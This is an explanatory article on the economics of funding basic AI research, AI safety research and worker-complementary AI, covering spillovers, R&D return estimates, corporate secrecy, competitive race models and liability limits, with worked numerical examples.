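# Public and academic funding of AI safety research and of AI that complements workers

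## What does it mean to say that research is underprovided?

Companies fund most artificial intelligence (AI) research, and they choose projects mostly for expected profit. Governments, universities and foundations fund the rest through grants, salaries, contracts and shared computers. Many economists think this arrangement leaves some valuable work underfunded. Three kinds of work come up most often in the debate over AI. Basic research seeks general understanding without a particular product in mind. AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended, and to detect and limit the harm they can do. Human-complementary AI raises the value of what workers can do rather than doing their tasks for them.

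To call such work "underprovided" is to claim that the market produces less of it than would be best for society. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank that doubts the case for public funding, traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who suggested in 1605 that pure science underpins applied science but that no individual could capture its full benefits. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research office, used the same reasoning in 1945 to urge Washington to keep funding science in peacetime. Cato adds that Bush feared losing the scientists recruited for the war, which may well be true but concerns his motives rather than the argument. Around 1960, two economists linked to the RAND Corporation stated the argument more precisely.

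### Why a firm stops short

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Clean air is the usual example. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) explains in a chapter on the economics of research that ideas come close to being public goods, because any number of people can use the same finding at once and a firm that puts a discovery to work usually reveals something about it. Even learning that something is possible helps a rival work out how to do it. Calling something a public good does not mean that a government has to produce it or that nobody would supply it privately.

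A spillover is a benefit from research that goes to people or firms other than the one that paid for it. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) gives the standard case, in which one firm improves a product and others "free-ride" on the improvement. Appropriability is the share of a result's value that its funder can capture as profit. An externality is any cost or benefit, such as pollution or a spillover, that falls on people outside a transaction and does not show up in its price.

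Suppose a project costs $10 million. The firm that pays for it expects to capture $8 million of the benefit, and everyone else would gain $20 million. The total benefit is $28 million, so the project would leave society $18 million better off, but the firm would lose $2 million and does not go ahead. In general, a project with total benefit *B* and cost *C* is worth doing when *B* > *C*, but a firm that captures only a share *a* of the benefit goes ahead only when *aB* > *C*. In this example, *a* is 8/28, or about 29 percent. The lower *a* is, the more projects there are that would benefit society but lose money for the firm.

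A grant of slightly more than 2 would change the firm's decision. The public would pay about 2, other people would gain 20, and the firm would still put in nearly 8 of its own. This is the attraction of subsidies, but it depends on numbers that no official can observe directly, and small changes to them reverse the answer:

| Cost | Funder captures | Effect on others | Does the firm go ahead alone? | Is the project worth doing? |
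|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | +20 | No | Yes, and a subsidy just above 2 is enough |
| 10 | 11 | +20 | Yes | Yes, but a subsidy buys nothing extra |
| 10 | 8 | +1 | No | No, because the total benefit is only 9 |
| 10 | 12 | −5 | Yes | No, because the total benefit is only 7 |

A project that would bring others a gain of 1 looks the same from the outside as one that would bring them 20, because no firm will pay for either.

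### Nelson and Arrow

Richard Nelson's 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* explained why appropriability is likely to be especially low for basic research. The results of such research are often useful in markets where the funder does not do business. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera, found that they later survived a fresh culture that should have killed them, and changed course to find out why. A company with a narrow product line could rarely profit from such a surprise, though one that sells many different things has a better chance. Long delays and high risk further discourage firms, and Nelson assumed that natural laws could not be patented.

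Nelson also argued that if private laboratories do any basic research, and its benefits spill over to others, society should fund more of it. Laboratories presumably stop where the last dollar of research just pays for itself, so once the spillovers are counted, that dollar must be worth more to society than it costs. The argument assumes that public and private research are interchangeable and cost the same. Nelson conceded that they are not quite interchangeable, so the argument is not conclusive.

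In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow treated invention as the production of information and found three reasons why markets handle it badly.

- **Risk.** Nobody can predict what research will find, and firms cannot insure against failure, because a firm with such insurance would have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but only imperfectly.
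- **Limited appropriability.** If tests show that a metal resists heat, every later user of the metal benefits, and so does every inventor who then thinks of testing related metals. No workable patent law could collect from all of them. Selling the information directly is awkward too: buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and then they have it for nothing.
- **Increasing returns in use.** A finding costs the same to produce whether one firm uses it or a thousand do. The ideal price for using it is therefore close to zero, which gives no one a reason to produce it.

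Patents and secrecy are a substitute for subsidy because they raise the funder's share of the benefits from research. But the more they succeed at this, the fewer people use the result.

Arrow showed that even a perfect patent would not always close the gap. Suppose buyers purchase 10 − *p* units of a product at price *p*, and competing firms sell it at their unit cost of 8. An invention then cuts the cost to 2. The inventor earns most by charging a royalty of 4 per unit, which makes the price 6 and brings in 16 on sales of 4 units. Buyers gain a further 6 from the lower price, which the inventor does not receive. If firms could use the invention free and sold at the new cost of 2, the total gain would be 30. If the invention cut the cost only from 8 to 7, the inventor would collect the entire gain that occurred. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions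 in particular.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest for basic research, since its output is mainly an input to other research. That reasoning has largely held up. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still agreed with most of the original paper but admitted to having been wrong about patents, because courts have allowed them on isolated genes, purified proteins and other things close to natural phenomena. Nelson had also come to think that "market failure" explains too little, because saying that companies do basic research badly does not explain why universities do it well. That depends on how scientific communities work and on their habit of publishing.

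### A different reason for each kind of work

The argument that basic AI research is underprovided rests on spillovers. If a laboratory works out why a training method succeeds and makes the result public, every competitor can use it. The strength of this effect in practice is less obvious than the theory suggests. Nelson lists computer science among the fields where researchers seek deep understanding with practical problems very much in mind. Results of that sort are useful enough that companies fund some of the work themselves, and they may keep what they find secret.

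Safety research also has spillovers, since a technique for catching faults in one company's model may work on another's. It can be underprovided for a second reason that does not apply to basic research. When an AI system does damage, some of the cost can fall on people who neither built it nor bought it, and a developer who does not pay for that damage earns nothing by preventing it. For example, a safety project might cost 10 and save the developer 4 in repairs and lost customers, other developers 3, and bystanders 9. The project is worth doing because its benefits total 16, but the developer will not do it because its own share is only 4. A subsidy of just over 6 would fix this. A rule that made the developer pay for harm to bystanders would also work, because it would raise the developer's return to 13, but such a rule would not help if spillovers were the only problem.

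The complaint about human-complementary AI concerns which technologies companies choose more than how much research they do. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Two of their three imagined tools for aircraft maintenance show the contrast. One guides an untrained person through each step, so that the trained mechanic's knowledge loses its value; the other helps a trained mechanic diagnose harder faults. An airline might buy either, but the paper argues that misaligned incentives, habits built up by past investment, and an ideology that favours automation all tilt the choice toward replacing expertise. This argument needs more support than the other two. A fall in mechanics' wages is not in itself a market failure in the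 economic sense, because employers or passengers may gain what the mechanics lose. Counting the ideology as an externality would also require identifying who bears the harm.

### How to tell a shortage from a low budget

A claim that market failure has left research underprovided has to name a benefit or cost that does not fall on the funder, and give some reason to think it is large enough to make the project worth its price. Low spending alone is not enough evidence, since the work may be of little value. Showing that the work is "basic" is not enough either. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, judges public investment in research by its net public value, regardless of how abstract the work is.

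The National Research Council points out that economists predicted companies would fund too little fundamental research, not that they would fund none. Critics sometimes treat the research that companies do fund as a refutation, but it doesn't show that there is enough.

Markets can also overspend on research, which the council says often goes unmentioned in public testimony. A firm may redesign a whole product to add one small feature, because the feature takes customers from a rival. Many firms may chase the same large prize, each ignoring how its entry lowers the others' chances. Firms may also race, because being six months ahead with new software can be worth a great deal to a company, even if it is worth very little to users, who would have had the software soon anyway. The council still presumed that markets generally underinvest in research, but it took this waste as a reason to pay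 closer attention to where public money goes. That seems right for AI, where companies could plausibly be spending too much on getting a product out first and too little on other work.

A market failure does not mean that a government would do better. Arrow thought research needed public or other non-profit funding, but he saw no good way to set the amount. He suggested that officials could probably do no more than adjust spending according to past rates of return. Others oppose public funding altogether, including the biochemist Terence Kealey, who argued in a 1996 book that science would do better without it. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes Kealey's reading of the history as wide but selective.

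### How much public and private money goes into AI

In the United States, private money for AI is many times larger than public money, though the published totals measure different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI spending from 2013 to 2024, including $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $0.65 billion in more flexible agreements. The report compares this twelve-year total with $285.9 billion of US private investment in 2025 alone. The report's growth rate implies private investment of about $110 billion in 2024, roughly 19 times that year's public spending of about $5.9 billion.

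Even that ratio is a poor guide to research funding. "Private investment" here means venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies, which may spend the money on chips, salaries or advertising, or leave it in the bank. It also omits what established firms pay for out of their own revenue, such as most of Google's capital spending, which exceeded $150 billion in 2025. Public contracts are often purchases, and the Department of Defense accounted for about 74 percent of spending on contracts and flexible agreements in 2024. Grants come closest to research funding. About four-fifths of them that year came from the health department and the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of university science outside medicine.

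A narrower count comes from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates government research on computing. Its agencies spent $3.12 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2023, and Congress provided $2.98 billion for 2024. About $1.8 billion of the 2024 figure was for work mainly about AI, and the rest was for AI work within other fields, such as robotics and data analysis. Stanford's total for 2024 is almost twice as high, probably because it includes purchases and defines "AI-related" more loosely.

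The newest figure comes from a supplement published in May, in which NITRD (2026) put the president's request for AI research in fiscal 2026 at $2.8 billion, down from a request of $3.3 billion for 2025, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same agencies. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the 2026 budget proposal included $181.4 billion for all research and development, so AI's share was about 1.5 percent. NITRD says the AI money is meant to complement industry's and to support foundational methods, human-AI collaboration, and security and resilience, among other things, a list that touches on all three kinds of work at issue. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reported that for fiscal 2027 the administration proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10 percent cut to nondefense research and development. Both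 budgets are requests, and Congress can depart from them.

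## Do companies do too little basic AI research?

The best-known estimates suggest that research and development (R&D) is worth much more to society than it earns for its funders. These estimates cover R&D as a whole. Whether the gap applies to AI depends on how much basic research AI companies do and how much of it they share.

### Estimates for the whole economy

One company's research can help another company by giving it ideas, or hurt it by taking away its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close American firms were to each other in the kinds of technology they patent and, separately, in the industries they sell in. A maker of hospital scanners and a maker of car cameras might patent similar technology but sell in different industries, so they can learn from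 each other without competing.

To measure closeness on the technology map, the economists list the share of each firm's patents that falls in each technology class. If *T<sub>i</sub>* is firm *i*'s list of shares, its closeness to firm *j* is

*TECH<sub>ij</sub>* = (*T<sub>i</sub>* · *T<sub>j</sub>*) / (|*T<sub>i</sub>*| |*T<sub>j</sub>*|).

The result is 1 when the two lists match and 0 when the firms have no class in common. If one firm patents only in imaging and another splits its patents evenly between imaging and batteries, their closeness is about 0.71. The pool of research that firm *i* might learn from is the sum of every other firm's accumulated R&D, each multiplied by that firm's closeness to firm *i*. A second pool, based on sales, measures research by competitors.

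The economists then measured how a firm's market value, patents, productivity and own R&D change with the two pools. Because a promising new field could raise everyone's research and profits at once, they also used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which alter R&D spending for other reasons. The benefits of learning from other firms' research outweighed the losses from competition, and the social return to R&D was at least twice the private return. If the losses had been larger, the usual belief that firms do too little research could have been wrong.

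Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2015. They estimated the return on additional R&D at 57.7 percent for society and 13.6 percent for the firm. The ratio had risen from about three in the mid-1980s to about four. When they relied on the tax changes, the link between other firms' research and a firm's market value fell by two-thirds, but the effect on productivity remained. Part of the simple correlation with market value may therefore reflect booms in whole fields.

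Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, took a much simpler route. Suppose the United States stopped innovating for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save a year's R&D, about 2.7 percent of national income. But every later improvement would arrive a year late, leaving people about 1.8 percent poorer each year than they would have been. If *g* is the growth rate, *r* the rate at which people discount future income, and *x*/*y* the share of income spent on R&D, then

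benefit per dollar = (*g*/*r*) / (*x*/*y*) = (0.018/0.05) / 0.027 ≈ 13.3.

This method counts failed projects and duplicated work as costs, and customers who merely switch companies cancel out. Its weakness is that it credits R&D with all growth in income per person. Jones and Summers therefore tried other assumptions, one at a time:

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 of R&D |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.3 |
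| Benefits arrive 10 years late | $8.1 |
| Benefits arrive 20 years late | $4.9 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker counts as a cost of innovation | $4.0 |
| Official statistics understate growth by 1.1 points a year | $21.5 |

They settle on about $5 as a conservative figure. Even if half of all growth needed no investment of any kind, the $4.0 in the table would fall only to $2.0.

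These are average returns, but a government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar. Jones and Summers argue that the two returns may be similar because nobody can predict which projects will succeed. At one venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted later returns. The argument is reasonable for basic research but weaker wherever funders can identify the best projects and fund them first.

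None of these figures isolates basic research. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) tried to, using data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. As Nelson had predicted, firms active in more industries spent a larger share of their research money on basic work. The paper used this pattern and patent citations to estimate a model of the whole economy in which firms ignore 68 percent of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries.

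In their model, total research spending is not far from ideal, but too little of it goes to basic research and too much to applied. A tax credit at the same rate for all research makes the excess of applied work worse. The best policy in the model subsidises basic research by 49 percent and applied research by 11 percent, and it still helps if firms mislabel a good deal of their applied work as basic. The 68 percent depends on the model's assumptions and is not a direct measurement. Still, it is a reason not to treat AI companies' very large research budgets as evidence that they do enough basic research.

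### The retreat of large companies from science

Big American companies once ran famous scientific laboratories, and many have since closed them or turned them toward products. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 4,068 listed companies to the scientific papers their employees published between 1980 and 2006. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut their output by about 25 percent per decade, mostly in highly cited papers and leading journals. IBM published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its annual patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006.

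Arora and his co-authors found that companies did less research and that the value of their existing research also fell. This suggests that research had become less beneficial to companies. Higher costs would also have led companies to do less research, but would have made their existing research more valuable, much as higher building costs raise the price of existing houses. Among companies with established research programmes, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock-market value in the 1980s and about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s.

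The premium that buyers paid for an acquired company's scientific papers fell almost to zero, while the premium for its patents did not fall. This suggests that companies were doing less science, and not only publishing less of it, since a buyer should still pay extra for good scientists who don't publish. New patents drew on science as much as before, so science seems to have lost value to the companies paying for it without becoming less useful.

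One explanation is that rivals were benefiting more from companies' research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, counted how often companies' papers were cited in their own patents and in their rivals' patents. Companies did more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it. Citations by rivals also grew faster from 1980 to 2015. The economists do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory fits the pattern. Xerox profited from the laser printer, which was close to its main business, but Apple and Microsoft profited more than Xerox did from the laboratory's graphical interface.

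The decline could also reflect a sensible division of labour in which universities do the science, start-ups turn it into inventions and large companies bring the products to market. In one survey of American firms, 49 percent of those that had innovated said their most important new product came from an outside source. This arrangement produces enough basic research only if somebody pays universities to do it.

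### Why AI looked like an exception

In the 2010s AI companies seemed to be doing a lot of basic research. They hired academics and let them publish, and their rivals used the results. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind most of today's large language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it and released ChatGPT in 2022, creating a serious competitor to Google.

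Companies can benefit from giving away work like this. According to Semafor's 2024 news article *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the freedom to publish helped draw academics into companies. Google could also use the transformer in its own products. An idea is worth more to a company that already has the data, computers and customers to exploit it. A thesis by Hartmann proposes that such data partly explain why corporate AI research grew while corporate science in general declined.

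Universities and companies both contributed to distillation, which trains a small AI model to imitate a large one. Researchers at Cornell had the idea first. Almost a decade later, a team at Google used the company's speech and image data to show that it worked for neural networks at scale. Google wanted models small enough for phones, but it published the method, which was useful to others too.

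Companies have done research that universities could not do since well before AI. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found that American companies took up research in the 1920s, when American universities were behind the world's best. In AI, universities' main handicap has been a shortage of data and computing power.

### How far companies have stopped publishing

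Commercial competition has since given AI companies more reason to keep their research secret. Semafor reported that by early 2024, leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. A July 2026 article in *Science*, excerpted by the blog Roughly Daily, was headlined "AI's top startups are barely publishing their research." The month before, The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was urging academics to publish more open research because frontier companies were publishing less.

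AI developers now share less about how they train their models. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable AI models and made it open source for only 4. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source training code were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) likewise describes the industry as withholding key information.

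These numbers are only a rough guide to basic research. A company can publish an important idea without releasing the code for its latest product, and the total number of AI papers is still rising. The leading companies have clearly become more secretive, but it is harder to say how much basic knowledge they are withholding.

### What secrecy gains and what it costs

A company captures more of the benefit of its research if it can keep the results secret. Suppose a research project costs a company 10 and adds 15 to the profits from its own products. If the company published the result, others would gain 30, but competitors using it would take 7 of the company's profits. The company would lose 2 overall, so it would not do the research if it had to publish. If it can keep the result secret, it earns 5 and goes ahead. Society then gains 5, compared with 28 if the result were published and 0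 if the research were not done.

Now suppose that competitors would take only 3. The company would make a profit of 2 even if it published, so secrecy would not lead to any extra research. It would add 3 to the company's profits but reduce the total gain to society from 32 to 5. Secrecy therefore helps society only when it leads to research that would not otherwise happen, and even then it limits the research's value. Competitors may also each spend another 10 to find what the company has kept secret.

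Subsidizing research without requiring publication does not fix this. In the first example, the company already does the work, so a grant with no conditions would only add to its profits. To get the result published, the public would have to pay a little more than 7 and make publication a condition.

Some people do not want AI results to spread at all. A researcher in the *Science* article argued that AI research, whether open or secret, could speed up models that threaten society, for example by strengthening cyberattacks. If so, some of the 30 in the example should be negative. The estimates for R&D as a whole cannot settle this, because they average over everything from vaccines to software. The objection is strongest for methods that make models more capable in general, and weaker for work such as studying why a model makes particular mistakes.

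### What academics and companies each contribute

Companies now build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025 to industry, 5 to collaborations between industry and academia, and 1 to academia alone. But this count favours organisations that can afford to train large models, and many of the ideas used in those models may have come from elsewhere.

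*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI papers by industry, academic and mixed teams over 25 years. All-industry teams were more likely to write highly cited papers, and several times more likely to produce a model that beat all earlier ones. All-academic teams published most of the research, and their papers were several times more likely to count as unconventional. Mixed teams had the most impact overall, but their work was less novel than that of academic teams. These differences remained after accounting for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

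A paper about a famous company's model may attract citations partly because many people use the model, and a paper may be unusual because its idea is bad. The comparison also leaves out research that companies never published, an omission that matters more each year. Still, the pattern fits the theory of basic research, which would predict that companies do well at work with visible benefits while academics try more ideas that may not work.

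Some economists see this as a healthy specialisation. Borsato and Llerena (2024), in *The US university-industry link in the R&D of AI*, compare it to the United States before the Second World War, when large companies dominated innovation and worked closely with universities. They say universities now concentrate on the most basic research and on training people in fundamental science, while companies develop most of the technology. They reject the common worry that working with companies pulls universities away from their proper role, arguing that funders of science have always hoped for practical returns. But if companies are leaving the most basic research to universities, funding it there becomes more important.

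### Which questions still lack a sponsor

Companies probably spend plenty on some basic questions. Suppose a company plans to spend $5 billion on training models, and a better understanding of the training process would cut that by 2 percent. The company would save $100 million, enough to pay for a large research team even if every competitor learned the method a year later. Anthropic's spending on computing power is quadrupling each year, according to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. If the training bill grew at that rate, the same 2 percent would be worth $400 million a year later. Companies therefore have good reason to study how performance improves with more data and computing power, why training sometimes fails, and how to get more from each chip. Much of this is basic research by any reasonable definition, and it would be hard to argue that the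 world spends too little on it, but the public has a problem getting access to the results.

Work on very different approaches to AI is harder to finance. A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips and thousands of staff devoted to one kind of model gains little from a long shot that might make that investment obsolete, especially if a competitor could copy it. Companies fund some long shots, but academic papers are more novel, which suggests that companies fund fewer. Borsato and Llerena also cite earlier researchers' warnings that industry's growing role may narrow the range of topics AI researchers study.

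Companies have even less commercial reason to fund independent checks of their work. A company gains little by paying outsiders to find out that its published results do not hold up, and competitors rarely have the access to check them properly. Even testing a model for fairness can be expensive. The MIT researcher Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan in 2023 that one way to audit a company's model is to build another model to compare it with, which takes resources that most universities lack. The commercial case for studying how AI systems perform in daily use is also weak, because the people who would benefit are scattered and mostly don't buy research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points to gaps in research on the safety and reliability of AI in everyday use.

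Finally, the largest companies benefit from research on how to build good models cheaply, but they have little reason to publish findings that would help others do the same. Open research on this therefore needs other funders, such as the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The institute's OLMo 3.1 Think model has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI nevertheless reports comparable results on several benchmarks, and credits careful selection and cleaning of OLMo's training data.

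## Why might AI developers invest too little in safety?

AI developers spend money on safety, and some of that spending improves their products. They might still spend less than would be best for society, for four reasons. AI systems can harm people who never bought them. Competitors can copy safety methods without paying for them. Companies are under pressure to release new models early. And the worst accidents could cost more than any company owns. The remedy depends on the reason. For example, a grant can pay for a method that everyone would copy, but it won't slow down a company hurrying to beat a competitor.

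### Harm to people outside the sale

When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without that person's consent, the victim suffers but the developer's costs stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a market failure. It adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that affects many people slightly, appears late or is hard to trace. Courts can sometimes make a company pay, but it is unclear how existing law applies when one company develops a model, another builds an application on it, a third deploys the application and a customer misuses it.

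AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make the problem worse. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having an agent do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person check the result. A company that skips the checks keeps the savings, while other people bear part of the cost of any mistakes. The argument is theoretical and is weakest where the company itself would suffer from the mistakes.

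Most technologies harm some outsiders, but a large enough AI disaster would hurt the developer too. That gives developers a reason to be careful, though probably not a strong enough one. A company that takes a risk keeps the profit if all goes well and bears only part of the loss if it doesn't. Developers may also take too much risk because nobody can predict the long-run effects of using AI widely. Making developers pay for harm would do little to reduce dangers they cannot foresee, while research into how AI systems fail would do more.

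### Methods that competitors can copy

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect its results to spread through the whole field even if a company protects them for a while, partly because AI researchers are used to publishing openly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that a company has to pay large up-front costs for safety research before it knows whether the work will succeed.

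Spillovers can delay research even when one company would profit from funding it alone. Suppose a new test for dangerous behaviour would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of four companies $12 million. Any of them would gain $2 million by paying for it. But each would gain $12 million if one of the others paid, so they may all wait.

Companies have one reason to share safety methods that doesn't apply to their other research. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because it could damage the whole industry's reputation. A company therefore benefits when its competitors are safer, so secrecy should be less of a problem for safety methods than for methods that make models more capable. But someone still has to pay for the work, and companies can benefit from the industry's good reputation without contributing.

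### Pressure to release early

A company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less careful competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this with three evenly matched companies. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and are trying to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out all three. In the model, they reach their goal in 18 months if they compete freely, compared with 69 months if they all follow one rule that maximises their combined value.

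In the model, a company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%.

Here *N* is the number of companies (3), *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future income (0.25 percent), *κ* is the effect of a month's lead on a company's odds of winning the market (0.075), and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner (0.5). The first term is three times *r* because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term is the reward for getting ahead, which disappears if all the companies move together. Under the common rule, the companies would accept the delay if it reduced the hazard by just 0.25 percent.

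The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under the common rule. It would be 12 percent if getting ahead brought no reward, and 33 percent if companies still competed for the reward but each counted all of the hazard from its own research. The two pressures make each other worse, so removing either one greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose *κ* so that the companies would race at that speed. The model also fixes safety's share of computing power at 5 percent, so it shows companies moving too fast, which is a related but different problem from spending too little on safety.

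The model suggests that companies would offset part of the benefit of funding safety research by going faster. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent if companies keep their original speed, but only to 66 percent once they speed up in response.

Competition does not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can see each other's progress. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and is possible only when the leading model is ahead of safety knowledge. Both companies race if the risk is low and hold back out of pure self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

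In the simplest version, the risk is a constant *λ* per year whenever the leader is ahead of safety knowledge. Two evenly matched companies then earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing if

*λ* > (1 − *g*)*d*,

where *d* is the yearly growth in their profits when both race, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If racing raises profits by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the threshold is 10 percent a year. Below it, the companies do better by racing, even if the chance of disaster is nearly one in ten every year. This calculation includes only the companies' own lost profits. Self-interest can restrain a race, but perhaps only at a level of risk that the public would find far too high.

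Restraint is also harder when companies can hide their progress, because one could build a long lead before the others noticed. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading companies already have more capable systems internally than they offer the public. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down. On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, such an agreement does not slow the race.

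There is little direct evidence about how people behave under competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. That fits the theory, but the game was short, and the finding came from exploring the data, not from testing a prediction registered in advance.

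### Losses too large to pay

Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. A precaution that prevented the accident and cost $200 million a year would be well worth it for society but not for the company.

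Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if a court can order it to pay but cannot collect the money. The idea comes from the legal economist Steven Shavell. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies it to AI legal-help start-ups, which often have little money. These companies also limit their liability in their contracts, and many customers would find it too expensive to sue.

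A law that made developers pay for all the harm they cause would, on paper, fix the problem of harm to outsiders, but it could not recover more than a developer is able to pay. Some proposals therefore add compulsory insurance. A developer owned by a very large company could pay more than a start-up, but a trillion-dollar accident would exceed what almost any company could pay.

### Who pays for a safer chatbot

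Most safety failures are much smaller. A travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models who would pay to prevent this when one company provides the AI model and several competing businesses use it. The businesses, here travel agencies, bear the cost of accidents, such as fines and lost reputation. The provider earns fees from the agencies. Events happen in this order:

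1. The provider chooses *n*, the number of examples it will use for extra safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency chooses *k*, the number of examples of its own that it will add.
4. The agencies compete by deciding how much to sell.

Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step, because the provider's choice depends on how it expects the agencies to respond. If *E* is the effective amount of safety data, an agency's cost for each booking is

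*c* = *a* + *b* / *E*<sup>*β*</sup>, where *E* = *k* + (*n* + 1)<sup>*ρ*</sup>.

- *a* is what a booking would cost with a perfectly trained model.
- *b* is the extra cost of accidents if nobody does any extra safety training, in which case *E* is 1.
- *β* is how quickly accidents decline as the amount of data grows.
- *ρ*, which is between 0 and 1, is how well the provider's general examples carry over to the agencies' own work.

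For example, let *a* be $50 and *b* be $10, and let *β* and *ρ* both be 0.5. With no extra training, a booking costs $60. If the provider uses 99 examples, *E* rises to 10 and the cost falls to $53.16. If the agency then adds 15 examples of its own, *E* is 25 and the cost is $52.

An agency stops adding examples when the next one costs more than it earns. Suppose an example costs the agency $40, and each dollar off the cost of a booking adds $1,000 to its profit. When *E* is 25, one more example cuts the cost by about 4 cents, which is worth $40, so the agency stops there. It aims for 25 whatever the provider does:

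| Provider's examples (*n*) | Their contribution to *E* | Agency adds (*k*) | Total *E* | Cost of a booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 | 25 | $52.00 |
| 99 | 10 | 15 | 25 | $52.00 |
| 399 | 20 | 5 | 25 | $52.00 |
| 899 | 30 | 0 | 30 | $51.83 |

Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from the others, so part of its gain is profit the others lose. With five agencies whose trips are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cost cut is worth about 3.7 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the whole industry. If the agencies cared only about their joint profit, they would stop investing in safety when *E* was about 10.5.

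The provider may do too little because it gets only part of the benefit from its work. If its examples cost $5 each, going from 99 to 399 would cost it $1,500. Each of the five agencies could then buy ten fewer examples, saving them a total of $2,000. But if the provider can bargain for only half of that saving, it gets $1,000 and does not go ahead. The agencies would be better off sharing the cost of the extra work, but each negotiates its fee separately.

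In this example, the provider's choice wastes money but does not make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. When agencies add nothing, the provider's choice can make the chatbots less safe.

The effect of a minimum safety rule depends on whether it applies to the finished chatbots or to the provider. A rule for finished chatbots has no effect if it requires less than the agencies already do. If it required an *E* of 36, each agency would have to buy 11 more examples, and the provider would not cut back. Requiring the provider to use 399 examples would leave the chatbots exactly as safe as before, though at a lower total cost, while requiring 899 would make them safer. The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. While the agencies are still adding their own examples, public money for the provider's training mostly replaces the agencies' own spending,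 whereas a subsidy to the agencies makes the chatbots safer.

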